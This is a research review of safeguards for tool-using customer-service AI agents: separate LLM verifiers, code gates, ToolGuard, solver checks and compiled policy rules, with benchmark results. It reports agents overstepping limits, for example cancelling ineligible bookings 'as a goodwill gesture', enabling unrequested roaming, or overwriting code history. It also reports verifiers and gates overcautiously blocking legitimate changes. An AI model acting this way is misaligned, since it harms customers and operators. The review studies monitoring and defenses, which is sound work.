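A control experiment separated the benefit of a second check from the benefit of a separate verifier. The program had the acting GPT 5.4 agent review each of its own pending changes, using the same policy and checklist that the verifier would have received.

| GPT 5.4 set-up | pass^4 | Refusal tasks always passed, of 24 | Change tasks always passed, of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
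| No check | 0.46 | 18 | 5 |
| Agent checks itself | 0.50 | 20 | 5 |
| Separate verifier | 0.58 | 24 | 5 |

The self-check achieved a third of the verifier's gain. Both used the same underlying model, so greater ability can't explain the difference. The verifier's larger gain is consistent with the findings of Khullar and colleagues, since the verifier received the action in a fresh prompt, while the agent checked it as its own.

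But this is a single comparison with one model, and the difference in refusals comes from only four tasks. If the two methods were equally good, all four tasks would favor the same method one time in eight. A related result makes the verifier's advantage more believable. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) gave a GPT 5.4 agent a worked-out map of the procedure but no outside verifier, and its airline pass^4 rose only from 0.46 to 0.48.

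### What the verifier has to see

The researchers also removed parts of the verifier's input to see what it relied on. One experiment used a verifier without a checklist and removed everything the customer and agent had said to each other, leaving the policy, the tool calls and their results. In 104 runs of the change tasks, the verifier approved no legitimate changes. With the conversation restored, 27 of 104 runs succeeded.

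Nearly every change needs the customer's consent, so a verifier that can't see the conversation has to treat every change as unauthorized. Success on refusal tasks still rose from 95.8% to 99.0%, because every request in those tasks is forbidden and blocking everything is correct. Anyone who tests a verifier only on forbidden requests could therefore choose one that blocks legitimate changes too.

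Removing the policy text and leaving the verifier only the checklist raised the share of blocked calls from 44.1% to 60.1%. Success on change tasks fell from 44.2% to 28.8%, while refusals stayed perfect. Without the policy, the verifier also had to block a call whenever any checklist item was unmet, so it isn't clear how much of the extra blocking came from the missing text.

Some of it plausibly did. The researchers compared the generated checklist with the policy by hand and found that 5 of its 48 items were at least partly stricter. For example, the policy mentions how long refunds take, and one item required the agent to tell the customer this first. A verifier given the policy can recognize that such an item doesn't apply.

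The checklist seems useful too. GPT 5.4's pass^4 was 0.48 with the policy but no checklist, compared with 0.58 for the full system (interval for the difference, 0.02 to 0.20). Claude and Gemini also did better with the checklist, but the intervals for their differences include zero.

**The agent's own statements.** Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent's verifier, which sees much less. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tool results. Anthropic removed the prose so that the agent couldn't persuade the verifier to make a bad decision, and the tool results because they might contain an attacker's instructions. Adding both back made the verifier worse at catching unauthorized actions. Removing the user's messages along with the prose and tool results made it block actions that users had plainly asked for,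 much as in the airline experiment.

An airline can't copy this design directly, because its verifier needs the booking date, which is in a tool result, and can't interpret a customer's "yes" without the agent's question. But the verifier could refuse to count the agent's factual claims as evidence. On refusal tasks, the full PolicyGuard system passed two mutating calls. Both were invalid and relied on such claims. In one, the agent said that a $200 gift card would cover a $192 fare difference. In the other, it relied on a flight that didn't exist. The booking software rejected both calls, the first for lack of funds, but a tool with weaker checks might have run them.

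Even a verifier that receives the right kinds of input may lack context, because some systems shorten long text. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) notes that OpenAI's toolkit for building agents includes a trimmer that shortens tool outputs above 500 characters once they are more than two turns old. PolicyGuard shortens any message above 1,500 characters. If shortening removes the booking date, the verifier can't check the 24-hour rule.

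A verifier can miss fewer attacks when it has more context about the system it protects. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that its coding verifier's miss rate on attacks written by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. The main change was giving the verifier facts such as whether a code repository was public.

### A smaller verifier

Judging one call is a narrower job than running a conversation, so a cheaper model might be good enough. When GPT 5.4-mini checked a GPT 5.4 agent's calls, pass^4 was 0.52, halfway between the scores with no verifier and with the full-size one. The agent passed 22 of the 24 refusal tasks and 4 of the 26 change tasks in every trial. Each trial cost about 13% less than with the full-size verifier.

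When GPT 5.4-mini was both agent and verifier, pass^4 rose from 0.20 to 0.36. The agent attempted more forbidden actions for the verifier to stop, and the number of refusal tasks it always passed rose from 9 to 16. It still reliably completed only 2 of the 26 change tasks, compared with 1 before. Operators who choose a small agent to save money may therefore benefit more from a verifier, but it won't make the agent competent. With the GPT 5.4 agent, the two sizes of verifier differed by only three tasks, so it is uncertain how much performance is lost by using the smaller one.

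### The verifier makes mistakes too

A language model's verdict is probabilistic, so a verifier reduces the risk of a forbidden action without ruling it out. Each of the three agents succeeded in all 96 of its runs on the refusal tasks. Even if the runs were independent, 96 successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. The uncertainty is greater than that because the runs covered only 24 different tasks.

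The verifier sometimes blocks actions it should allow. A customer told the Gemini agent, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the verifier blocked the change because this wasn't the literal reply "yes". The agent succeeded in one of four runs, compared with four of four without a verifier. In another task, the verifier required the agent to formally offer insurance that the customer had already turned down, and the agent succeeded in two of four runs instead of four. Remediation is supposed to limit the harm from such blocks, but it didn't reliably do so here.

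The perfect refusal score also dropped when the simulated customer insisted that a supervisor had already approved the request. Under that condition, GPT 5.4 always passed 21 of the 24 refusal tasks with the verifier, compared with 18 without it.

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, set in retail. A simulated customer wants something that the policy forbids, tells a plausible story and changes tactics when the agent refuses. The researchers built their own version of PolicyGuard with a handwritten checklist and tested it on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It reduced the average failure rate across six models from 39.3% to 29.9%. The rate of forbidden actions was lower than these figures, because failures also include runs in which the agent resisted the manipulation but then didn't provide the legitimate alternative.

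The verifier helped the more resistant models less. For Claude Opus 4.8, the failure rate fell only from 28.2% to 25.3%. Hashemi Rad and colleagues also used a combined score, which credits an agent for refusing an attack only to the extent that it succeeds at similar legitimate requests. With the verifier, this score rose by only 2.0 points on average and fell for both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. ToolGuard's code checks reduced failures nearly as much as the verifier did, by 8.4 points, and raised the combined score by 8.6 points. This is a fairly strong argument against relying on a language model for checks that code can perform.

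In real use, the coding verifier sometimes misjudges what the user has approved. Anthropic reports that the verifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees, but let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the verifier identified the danger but interpreted the user's approval too broadly, such as by treating a request to clean up some proposed code changes as permission to overwrite their history. An airline verifier could make the same mistake by letting an agent cancel two bookings when the customer had agreed to cancel only one.

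An imperfect verifier can still be worth having, because the alternatives also make mistakes. Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers one dangerous command each among the usual permission requests. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the verifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

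### Does the same model have the same blind spots?

If agent and verifier are the same model, a rule that one misreads may also fool the other. Checking again wouldn't help with errors of this kind. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden action in 10% of conversations, the verifier can never see 30% of these errors, and each check catches 80% of the rest independently. After n checks, the share of conversations with an uncaught error is

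0.10 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20ⁿ)

This is 4.4% after one check and 3.1% after three, and it never goes below 3%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) calls this kind of limit a "blind-spot ceiling".

Part of the problem goes away when the same model checks the action from a fresh context. The paper cites a 2025 test in which 14 open models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves, but caught the same errors when someone else presented them. The airline results are similar. GPT 5.4 failed at least once on six refusal tasks as an agent but prevented all of those failures as a verifier, so it could evidently apply the rules it had broken.

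A different model might catch some of the errors that remain. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges of agents' work. Their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. They also differed in strictness, and GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements on coding tasks. A verifier from another company could therefore catch more violations but also block more legitimate requests.

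In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 samples of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude. A review by Claude in a new session and another by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so GPT-5.4 may have been a better reviewer. A lightweight model from another company did no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work. The evidence is weak because the records of the Claude reviews lack the raw model output, and reviewing a document differs from checking an action such as a cancellation.

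*PolicyGuard* used an agent and a verifier from the same company in every airline comparison. A GPT 5.4 agent might do better with Claude checking its tool calls, but these experiments did not test this.

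## Can program code check each action instead?

Program code can reliably stop actions that break rules it can check against the system's state, such as the airline's 24-hour cancellation window. In one experiment, four short checks raised a cheap agent's success rate on the airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. Code is much worse at judging whether a customer has agreed to something in conversation.

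### How a gate works

A gate is a function that runs on each proposed tool call before the tool does:

gate(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject

Reddy and colleagues, who define a gate this way, also require that it write nothing and call no language model, so the same call on the same data always gets the same answer. When a gate rejects a call, the surrounding program drops the call and gives the agent the reason in place of the tool's result. Multiple gates run in order, and the program acts on the first rejection.

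A gate for flight cancellations could look like this in Python, leaving out the set-up code:

```python
def cancellation_gate(tool_name, args, db):
    if tool_name != "cancel_reservation":
        return allow()

    booking = db.get_reservation(args["reservation_id"])
    flights = [db.get_flight(f.number, f.date) for f in booking.flights]

    if any(f.status in ("flying", "landed") for f in flights):
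        return reject("Part of the trip has been flown. Transfer to a human.")
    if db.now() - booking.created_time <= timedelta(hours=24):
        return allow()
    if any(f.status == "cancelled" for f in flights):
        return allow()
    if booking.cabin == "business":
        return allow()
    if booking.insurance:
        return allow()  # the customer's reason is not in the database

    return reject("Booked over 24 hours ago, and no other ground applies.")
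```

The gate fetches the reservation itself at every cancellation, whether or not the agent remembers to, and nothing the customer says can change the date the gate reads. If the agent accepts a customer's false claim that she booked this morning, the gate still rejects the call unless another ground applies. The gate allows the call if her claim is true. The agent has still skipped the lookup, but this can no longer lead to a cancellation outside the 24-hour window.

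This gate can't enforce the whole policy. Because the customer's reason isn't in the database, the gate allows every insured customer to cancel, so it lets some forbidden cancellations through. Rejecting all insured customers instead would block people who are entitled to cancel. The gate also doesn't check whether the customer said yes to the cancellation.

### The four-gate experiment

Reddy and colleagues built four gates for the airline tasks and compared gpt-4o-mini's results with and without them. Without the gates, 78% of failures raised no tool error. With them, successful runs rose from 74 to 105 out of 250, or from 29.6% to 42.0% (95% confidence interval for the gain, 4.0 to 21.2 points). When the researchers repeated the comparison with 15 new random seeds per task, success rose by almost the same amount, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

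The agent also became more consistent. It passed 13 tasks on all five attempts, up from 4. On the task where the customer gives a false booking time, agents with gates succeeded in all 16 attempts, while agents without gates succeeded in at most one.

Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks where a gate rejected something at least once. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could easily be chance.

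Even on the 26 tasks, two thirds of the runs with gates failed. A gate can stop a wrong action, but the agent still has to find the right one. On one task, the agent failed all five times after repeated rejections because it didn't find a permitted alternative. Most silent failures also remained, since there were about 137 without gates and the gates added only 31 successes. Many of the rest probably involve mistakes that none of the gates tested for, such as booking the wrong flight.

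### One good gate and one bad one

The researchers counted a blocked call as correctly blocked if the task's reference solution also avoids it. They tested the four gates and a fifth, for basic economy tickets, that they left out of the final set. They also measured how success changed when they removed each gate from the set of five.

| Gate | What it blocks | Calls blocked | Correct blocks | Change in success when removed |
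|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | Cancellations that the policy forbids | 161 | 161 (100%) | −2 points |
| Read before write | Changes to a record the agent hasn't read | 90 | 70 (78%) | +3 points |
| Baggage allowance | Removed bags, or wrong charges for free ones | 42 | 2 (5%) | +3 points |
| Passenger count | Changes to the number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) | +4 points |
| Basic economy | Forbidden changes to basic economy bookings | 18 | 15 (83%) | +6 points |

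Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate produced nearly all the gain. It made half of all the blocks, every one of them correct, and it was the only gate whose removal lowered success. But removing it lowered success by only 2 points, which is surprisingly little if it produced most of a 12-point gain. The removal figures have no confidence intervals and may be mostly noise. The gate's record of correct blocks and the task with the false booking time are stronger evidence for it.

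The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. Like the cancellation gate, it was deterministic, so it presumably made the same mistake whenever the same situation came up. An operator who tested only whether gates stop forbidden calls would not notice the mistake.

The 78% for the read-before-write gate is probably too low. The gate is supposed to block even a correct change if the agent hasn't read the record first. But the reference solution includes that change, so the comparison counts the block as an error. Unlike the other gates, this one needs the list of the agent's earlier calls as well as the database.

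Another reason for caution is that the researchers chose the four gates using gpt-4o-mini's results on the same airline tasks, and new random seeds don't address this. They also didn't test whether a stronger prompt about the same rules would have helped. The gain depends heavily on which tasks are included, and it was 30 points on eight tasks selected for this kind of failure.

### Stronger models

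GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same four gates. This is much weaker evidence than the gpt-4o-mini result, because the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points and the researchers didn't repeat the experiment. Success rose from 33.3% to 66.7% on the 18 tasks where a gate rejected a call, although results got worse on three of them. Success fell slightly on the other tasks.

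The gates rejected calls in 43 of GPT-5.2's 250 runs. Some of these rejections may have been false alarms, but the model evidently still attempted forbidden changes.

In a separate test with different models, the benefit varied a lot. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, had a language model turn the airline policy into 16 rules, then added a gate that checked calls to the six mutating tools against those rules. Success rose from 39% to 54% for Qwen3-235B (interval for the gain, 4 to 26 points). For the smaller but newer Qwen3.6-35B, it went from 73.0% to 75.5%, not a significant change.

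The gate was equally strict in both cases, but the agents behaved differently. Without a gate, Qwen3-235B attempted an action that broke a rule in 24% of runs, compared with 3.5% for Qwen3.6-35B. The smaller model mostly made other mistakes. In 38 of the 57 runs where it made a wrongful change, the only fault was in the call's details, such as the wrong flight or payment method, which a rule about who may change a booking can't detect.

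Operators can estimate this benefit before deploying a gate by running its rules over past conversations and counting the violations. If there are hardly any, the gate won't improve the success rate much. It may still be worth having if a rare violation would do serious damage.

### Blocking a call or showing the agent the facts

A rejection prevents the action and gives the agent a message about which rule applies. In the four-gate experiment, any part of the gain could have come from the message. Zhang, Kweon and Han separated the two effects by also testing Qwen3-235B with weaker ways of using the same rules. In one, the program added a summary to the result of each lookup or change, with details such as the booking's age and whether the rules allowed a cancellation. In another, it stopped a forbidden call once and explained why, but allowed the same call if the agent sent it again.

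| Set-up, 100 runs each | Success | Runs with a wrongful change | Rule-breaking changes carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 39% | 54% | 26 |
| Summary of the facts and rules | 52% | 38% | 4 |
| Warning that the agent can override | 49% | 44% | 8 |
| Gate | 54% | 35% | 0 |

The differences in success rate among the three safeguards are within the margin of error. This suggests that much of a gate's effect on success comes from giving the agent the right information. However, the summary appears only when the agent makes a lookup or a change, so an agent that cancels immediately doesn't see it in time.

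The gate was the only set-up that let no rule-breaking change through. Agents that could override the warning sometimes did so under pressure from the customer. In one run, the agent acknowledged that the reservation didn't qualify, accepted the customer's story about a colleague's promise, and cancelled "as a goodwill gesture". A summary might be enough for an operator who cares mainly about completed tasks, but the gate's guarantee is a strong reason to prefer it for irreversible actions or large refunds.

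### Tools that already enforce the rules

Adding a gate in front of a self-enforcing tool helps little, because the tool would reject the forbidden call anyway. Reddy and colleagues tested this with retail gates on eight tasks, and successful runs went from 40 to 37 out of 64, which is compatible with no effect. Part of the drop came from a bug that made a gate block corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. Duplicate checks can therefore do harm if they don't exactly match the tool's own rules.

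The other control was the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a general test of tool use. A gate that checked calls against the tools' definitions rejected nothing in 200 tasks. Success was 52.5% without the gate and 51.0% with it. Since the gate never blocked a call, the 1.5-point difference gives an idea of the random variation between runs. Agents in this test mostly failed by calling tools in the wrong order or misjudging the current state, and bad calls usually produced errors.

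These controls are small, and the second used a very simple gate, but they fit what Zhang, Kweon and Han found in published retail conversations. No model repeated a once-only change to an order, because the retail tools reject such calls. The unnecessary changes that did go through had wrong details or affected orders unrelated to the task, which their rules wouldn't have caught.

Operators who control the booking software can put the check inside the tool. A gate is more useful when they can't change the tool, or when they want stricter rules for the agent than for human staff.

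So far, the evidence that gates improve success comes almost entirely from one benchmark, set at a fictional airline. Reddy and colleagues looked for a second benchmark with permissive tools, rules that code can check, and tasks that often lead agents to break those rules, but they didn't find one. The closest was WorkBench, a set of office tasks, but agents rarely break a rule in these tasks, and only one of five gates rejected any calls.

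### ToolGuard writes the checks in advance

Writing gates by hand takes work, and an operator with hundreds of rules may not want to do it. IBM's ToolGuard, which Rabinovich and colleagues later used to detect near-misses, has a language model write them before deployment. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, describe the process:

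1. The model links each rule in the policy to the tools it affects and splits long rules into smaller ones.
2. For each rule, it writes examples of requests that comply and requests that don't. A human expert can correct the rules and examples at this point.
3. It turns the examples into software tests, with made-up database responses where necessary. A test might require the code to reject a booking for three passengers when only two seats are left.
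4. It writes a Python function for each rule, runs the tests, and revises the code until they all pass or it reaches a limit on attempts.

During a conversation, the surrounding program runs all the functions for a tool before the agent can use it. If any function detects a violation, the agent receives an explanation and has to revise its plan.

Later papers disagree about whether these functions can use the conversation. In the original design they can, because each function receives the call's arguments, the chat history and access to read-only tools. Zwerdling and colleagues say the chat history can show whether the customer agreed to a cancellation, or whether the agent made a required call earlier. However, they don't report separately how well the generated code judged consent, so their results don't show that it can do this reliably.

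ToolGuard was tested on 22 tasks from the original τ-bench in which the customer asks for something forbidden. Over ten attempts per task, it raised average success from 45.0% to 68.5% and the number of tasks the agent passed every time from 5 to 11. Showing the agent the policy again before each action and prompting it to reconsider raised that number only to 6. This is consistent with the finding that GPT 5.4 gained less from checking its own calls than from a separate verifier.

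All 22 tasks involve a forbidden request, so the experiment provides little evidence about over-blocking, which later comparisons did find. The generated rules also contain errors. Guards from the fully automatic process passed an average of 75% of the researchers' handwritten tests. ToolGuard's self-generated tests don't rule out such errors because, as *NOMOS* (2026) points out, they show that the code works only in the cases they cover.

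### Checking the rules with a logic solver

Ordinary code has to specify the order in which it tests conditions. With a solver, the operator writes the rules as logical statements, and general-purpose software works out whether a particular action is consistent with them. Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, used a solver called Z3 in this way. The cancellation rules could look like this:

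may_cancel ↔ not flown and (age ≤ 24 hours or airline_cancelled or business or (insured and covered_reason))

The double arrow means that the two sides are both true or both false. When the agent tries to cancel, the program adds the facts of the case and the statement that `may_cancel` is true. Z3 then tests whether all of this can be true at once. If the booking is 13 days old and none of the other grounds applies, it can't all be true, so the program blocks the call. Z3 also identifies a small set of statements that contradict each other, which the program passes to the agent as an explanation. The agent gets up to three chances to revise its plan.

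A solver is useful when many rules interact, because it considers them all together. But in this system, a language model, GPT-4o, extracts the facts the solver uses from the conversation and the call's arguments. If the agent never looked up the reservation, the only booking date in the conversation may be the one the customer gave. If that date is wrong, Z3 could approve a forbidden cancellation even though its logic is correct. The cancellation gate above avoids this problem by reading the date from the database.

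Missing facts cause a similar problem. Z3 searches for any combination of values that would make the action permissible, so if the extraction leaves out a relevant fact, Z3 can fill in a value that permits the action. The gate that Sankar and colleagues built in Lean instead rejects a call when data it needs is missing or malformed.

Winston and colleagues tested the solver on the airline tasks with GPT-4.1 as the agent, after correcting the translated rules by hand. The solver reduced the share of the agent's calls to change data that were invalid from about half to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct changes. Overall success improved only slightly, while consistency improved more. Between one trial and four, the success rate fell by 26% with the solver, compared with 40% without it.

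This result is less convincing than that of the four-gate experiment. The solver's main measured benefit is fewer invalid calls, and nearly a third of the remaining calls were invalid. Some of these may not have broken a rule, because a call can be permitted but wrong for the task. The experiment also didn't compare the solver with simpler code that applied the same rules, so it doesn't show that the solver was necessary.

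### What the database can't show

Going by *PolicyGuard*'s labels, a gate that makes its own lookups could decide 24 of the airline policy's 43 requirements. The rest, including the customer's consent, depend at least partly on the conversation.

A simple program could search the customer's last message for the word "yes". It would wrongly accept "yes, but only if I get the money back today" and wrongly reject "go ahead". It would also have to work out what the customer was agreeing to, which is usually in the agent's previous message. A programmer could add more phrases, but customers will keep using others. Giving the program access to the chat history, as ToolGuard does, doesn't solve these problems.

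A language model can also read the conversation and pass its conclusions to the code. The solver system does this, and so does *VeriGuard* (2025), which uses a language model to extract the inputs for its policy functions during the conversation. According to *NOMOS*, VeriGuard formally verifies those functions before deployment. The proof applies only to the code, so the model can still misread the customer.

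A gate that relies on such readings can make an agent worse. Zhang, Kweon and Han tried this on PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent carries out planned tasks at the right moment during a simulated week. A language model judged from the text which tasks were due, and the gate blocked all others. With Qwen3.6-35B, the gate blocked about 22 choices per run, 17 of them correct. The agent's score fell from 0.63 without any help to 0.55 with the gate, while showing the agent a list of its planned tasks raised the score to 0.72. Consent may be easier to judge than whether a task is due, but a mistaken reading would still block legitimate changes.

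Stored data also can't show whether the customer asked for a change. In the telecom domain, Qwen3-235B made changes outside the reference solution in 54% of runs. The account's current state allowed all of these changes, so a gate that checks only the database would not block them. In many cases, the model switched on roaming that nobody had requested.

The most promising solution is to collect consent in a form that code can read. In the design by Sankar and colleagues, the customer confirms the proposed change on a separate trusted screen, and the gate checks for a record of this confirmation. The agent can use the record only once, for that exact change, and only if the data hasn't changed since. A statement in the chat that the customer has agreed doesn't count. The code can then look up consent instead of having to interpret the conversation, and the screen would also let customers notice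 changes they hadn't asked for.

With this gate and an explanation after each block, small Qwen models completed 70.9% of tasks, compared with 72.7% without the gate. The difference isn't statistically significant. But these tests used a language model in place of the confirmation screen, so they don't show how many real customers would read the screen carefully or give up because of the extra step.

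## How can a written policy become correct rules?

A language model can draft usable rules from a written policy with little effort, but many of its drafts can't work as written, and software catches only some of the mistakes. Errors in these rules matter more than errors in a prompt, because a gate applies a bad rule as strictly as a good one. Someone also has to decide what the policy's unclear sentences mean before a program can enforce them.

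### Compiling a policy

In October 2026, researchers at a company called Corners described a compiler that turns a policy into a gate. Before it runs, people prepare a list of conditions that the gate can test, such as `cabin_is_basic_economy`, and write the code that evaluates each one. The list in *NOMOS* has 34 conditions for the airline, retail and telecom domains. The compiler then matches the policy's sentences to these conditions and to the right tools, in four passes:

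1. **Parse.** Code splits the policy into clauses and records which section each came from.
2. **Extract.** A language model maps each clause to a condition from the list and to the tools it should apply to. The model can only write rules of the form "block when this condition holds", because an earlier version that let it write freely sometimes reversed a rule. The compiler runs this pass five times, since the model's answers vary.
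3. **Resolve.** Code compares each draft rule with the tools' definitions and with two tables, one listing the tools that can satisfy a condition and the other the arguments that the condition reads. It repairs or rejects defective drafts, then keeps only rules that most of the five runs produced.
4. **Materialize.** Code writes out the remaining rules, each with the policy sentence it came from, and a report of every repair and rejection.

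For example, the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks `update_reservation_flights` when `cabin_is_basic_economy` is true.

Only the second pass uses a language model, a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4. Limiting the model to a fixed list makes its output easy to check, but people still do much of the work, because the compiler can't turn a sentence into a rule unless someone has written a condition for it.

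### Rules that can't work

The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. In some drafts, the language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer. The blocked tools included the two lookups that perform the authentication, so the agent could not have authenticated or helped any customer. The compiler repaired the rule by exempting those two lookups.

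In the airline domain, the model attached the consent requirement to eight read-only tools, so an agent would have needed the customer's consent just to check a flight's status. The table shows what happened to all the drafts.

| Outcome | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Draft rules from five runs | 79 | 53 |
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule requires consent for lookups | 5 | 0 |
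| The condition reads an argument the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the domain could ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers all tools and code can't narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| **All structural defects** | **29 (36.7%)** | **7 (13.2%)** |
| Too few of the five runs produced the rule | 3 | 1 |
| Duplicates merged | 42 | 45 |
| Rules in the final gate | 10 | 5 |

Only 10 of 79 airline drafts and 5 of 53 retail drafts became rules in the final gate. Most of the others were duplicates, as expected from five runs over the same policy, so these counts understate the language model's performance. The compiler rejected 27 airline drafts and only 3 retail drafts.

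The checks were still necessary. When the researchers drew a second set of drafts and compiled it with every check turned off, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules couldn't function. One of the retail rules was the authentication rule that blocks its own lookups.

A larger commercial model made similar mistakes. Six of its 91 draft rules for the airline domain used an argument that the tool didn't have. Another draft required authentication for all 14 of the agent's tools, although the airline domain has no authentication tool, so it would have blocked every call. The compiler accepted this rule, but the gate repeats some of the compiler's checks when it loads a set of rules, and it dropped the rule then.

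All these checks run in milliseconds because they need only the draft rule, the tools' definitions and the two tables, not the policy text. But the check for rules that block themselves tests one rule at a time, so it can miss two rules that each block the tools that would satisfy the other.

### A rule that works but is backwards

A rule can pass every structural check and still misstate the policy. The telecom policy requires the agent to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". During development, the compiler turned this into a rule that blocked payment requests while the customer had an overdue bill, which is the only time an agent should send one.

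To find rules like this, the compiler replays them over old conversations from an agent that had no gate:

1. Take the conversations in which the agent completed its task.
2. For each tool call, work out whether the new rules would have blocked it.
3. For each combination of a rule and a tool, calculate the share of calls blocked.
4. Flag any combination that blocks at least 90%.

The telecom rule blocked 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%). About half of the successful conversations included such a request, so the rule would have disrupted many of them. The same condition blocked none of the 44 calls to `resume_line`, which restores a suspended phone line, so the right repair was to remove the rule from the payment request tool and keep it on `resume_line`.

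Any operator that already has transcripts can run this test without new test cases or further model calls. But the only evidence that it works is that it caught one rule, and the researchers chose the 90% threshold with that rule in view. A successful conversation can also contain forbidden calls, so a high share of blocked calls doesn't always indicate a bad rule. In the airline domain, the consent rule would have blocked 5 of 6 bookings and 31 of 43 flight changes, mostly because the agent had made a second change after a single "yes".

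A rule that is wrong only in certain situations can easily stay below the threshold. For example, agents use `update_reservation_flights` to change cabins as well as flights, and the airline lets basic economy customers change cabin if they keep their flights. The compiled basic economy rule blocks these cabin changes anyway. The researchers examined 15 cabin changes that the rule blocked and found that the policy permitted 4 of them. The other 11 had different problems, such as the price or payment method.

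The researchers had also written 16 airline rules by hand as an independent standard, but their version of the basic economy rule contained the same mistake. The handwritten rules agreed with all 228 of the compiled gate's refusals. Only a language model's review of the refusals against the full policy revealed the error. Two sets of rules can therefore agree perfectly and both be wrong, especially if the same team produced them.

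### What the compiled rules achieved

The researchers tested the gate with a Gemma 4 agent on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks. To measure violations, they afterward checked the mutating calls in each conversation against the handwritten rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail. A clean success is a run that completes the task without breaking any handwritten rule. The table gives two figures each for violations and clean successes because the consent rule has two plausible readings.

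| Measure | Airline, no gate → gate | Retail, no gate → gate |
|---|---|---|
| Mutating calls that reached the tools | 353 → 116 | 611 → 582 |
| Violations, if every change needs its own "yes" | 66.3% → 2.6% | 30.8% → 6.9% |
| Violations, if one "yes" can cover several changes | 36.8% → 2.6% | 13.6% → 5.3% |
| Successful runs | 39.2% → 47.6% | 52.4% → 50.2% |
| Clean successes, if every change needs its own "yes" | 32.4% → 47.6% | 41.0% → 47.8% |
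| Clean successes, if one "yes" can cover several changes | 35.6% → 47.6% | 47.1% → 47.8% |

Violations fell substantially under either reading, but the effect on task success is less certain. The airline gain of 8.4 points has a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 18.0, and the small drop in retail could be due to chance. The agent became more consistent on the airline tasks, where pass^4 rose from 21.2% to 34.4% (interval for the gain, 0.8 to 25.6 points).

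With the gate, the agent made a third as many changes, which probably explains part of the airline gain. When the researchers repeated the airline test with Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model, the gate raised its success rate from 22.8% to 46.8% and cut its changes from 413 to 28 across 250 runs. Nearly half of the airline tasks call for a refusal, so an agent that changed almost nothing could reach about that score. Operators should therefore separately measure how many permitted changes still go through.

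Most of the 40 violations that remained in retail came from missing rules. Of these 40, 21 were violations of two clauses that the compiler never turned into rules, one on where refunds may go and the other on exchanging an item for the same item. Another 14 involved consent, mostly because the compiled consent rule didn't cover changes to a customer's stored address. The compiler produced drafts from only 8 of the 12 retail policy sections and 6 of the 8 airline sections. A missing rule causes no error, so an operator who doesn't audit the gate may never notice it.

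The 10 compiled airline rules did at least as well as the 16 handwritten ones, with a success rate of 47.6% compared with 42.8%. Rules drafted by the larger commercial model had a success rate of 46.4%. These results suggest that careful checking matters more than using the strongest model to draft the rules, although 50 tasks are too few to rule out moderate differences. The company hasn't released the compiler or the gate, but it has published all the rules it enforced, so outsiders can inspect them.

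### Does one "yes" cover two changes?

Suppose a customer wants to move to a later flight and add a checked bag. The policy requires the agent to list the details and get an explicit "yes" before making changes. The agent describes both changes, the customer says yes, and the agent makes two mutating calls. The second call violates the policy if each change needs its own confirmation, but not if one confirmation can cover everything the agent has just described.

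Without the gate, 104 of the 234 airline violations and 105 of the 188 retail violations depend on which of these readings is used. *NOMOS* uses the stricter reading for its main results and argues that the wording supports it. The argument is more convincing for retail, where the rule applies before "any action that updates the database", than for the airline, where it applies before "any actions that update the booking database". A human clerk would probably ask once for both changes, and most customers would find a second question annoying.

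A violation rate therefore depends on how someone read the policy as well as on what the agent did. An operator might take an agent out of service after hearing that it broke the rules in 66% of its changes, but would get a different impression from 37%, and both rates come from the same transcripts. The reading can also determine whether a safeguard seems to help. In retail, clean successes rose by a significant 6.8 points under the strict reading, but by only 0.7 points under the lenient one, which could easily be chance.

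Asking a language model to settle such questions didn't help much. The researchers took 160 mutating calls, about a third of them violations according to the handwritten rules, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge each one from the conversation and the relevant clauses. It agreed with the handwritten rules only 52% of the time, no better than chance for this sample. They then looked into all 77 disagreements:

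| Cause | Disagreements |
|---|---|
| Claude got a fact wrong | 30 |
| One "yes" for several changes | 24 |
| Whether the agent had to list the details first | 19 |
| The handwritten rules missed a violation | 3 |
| Unresolved | 1 |

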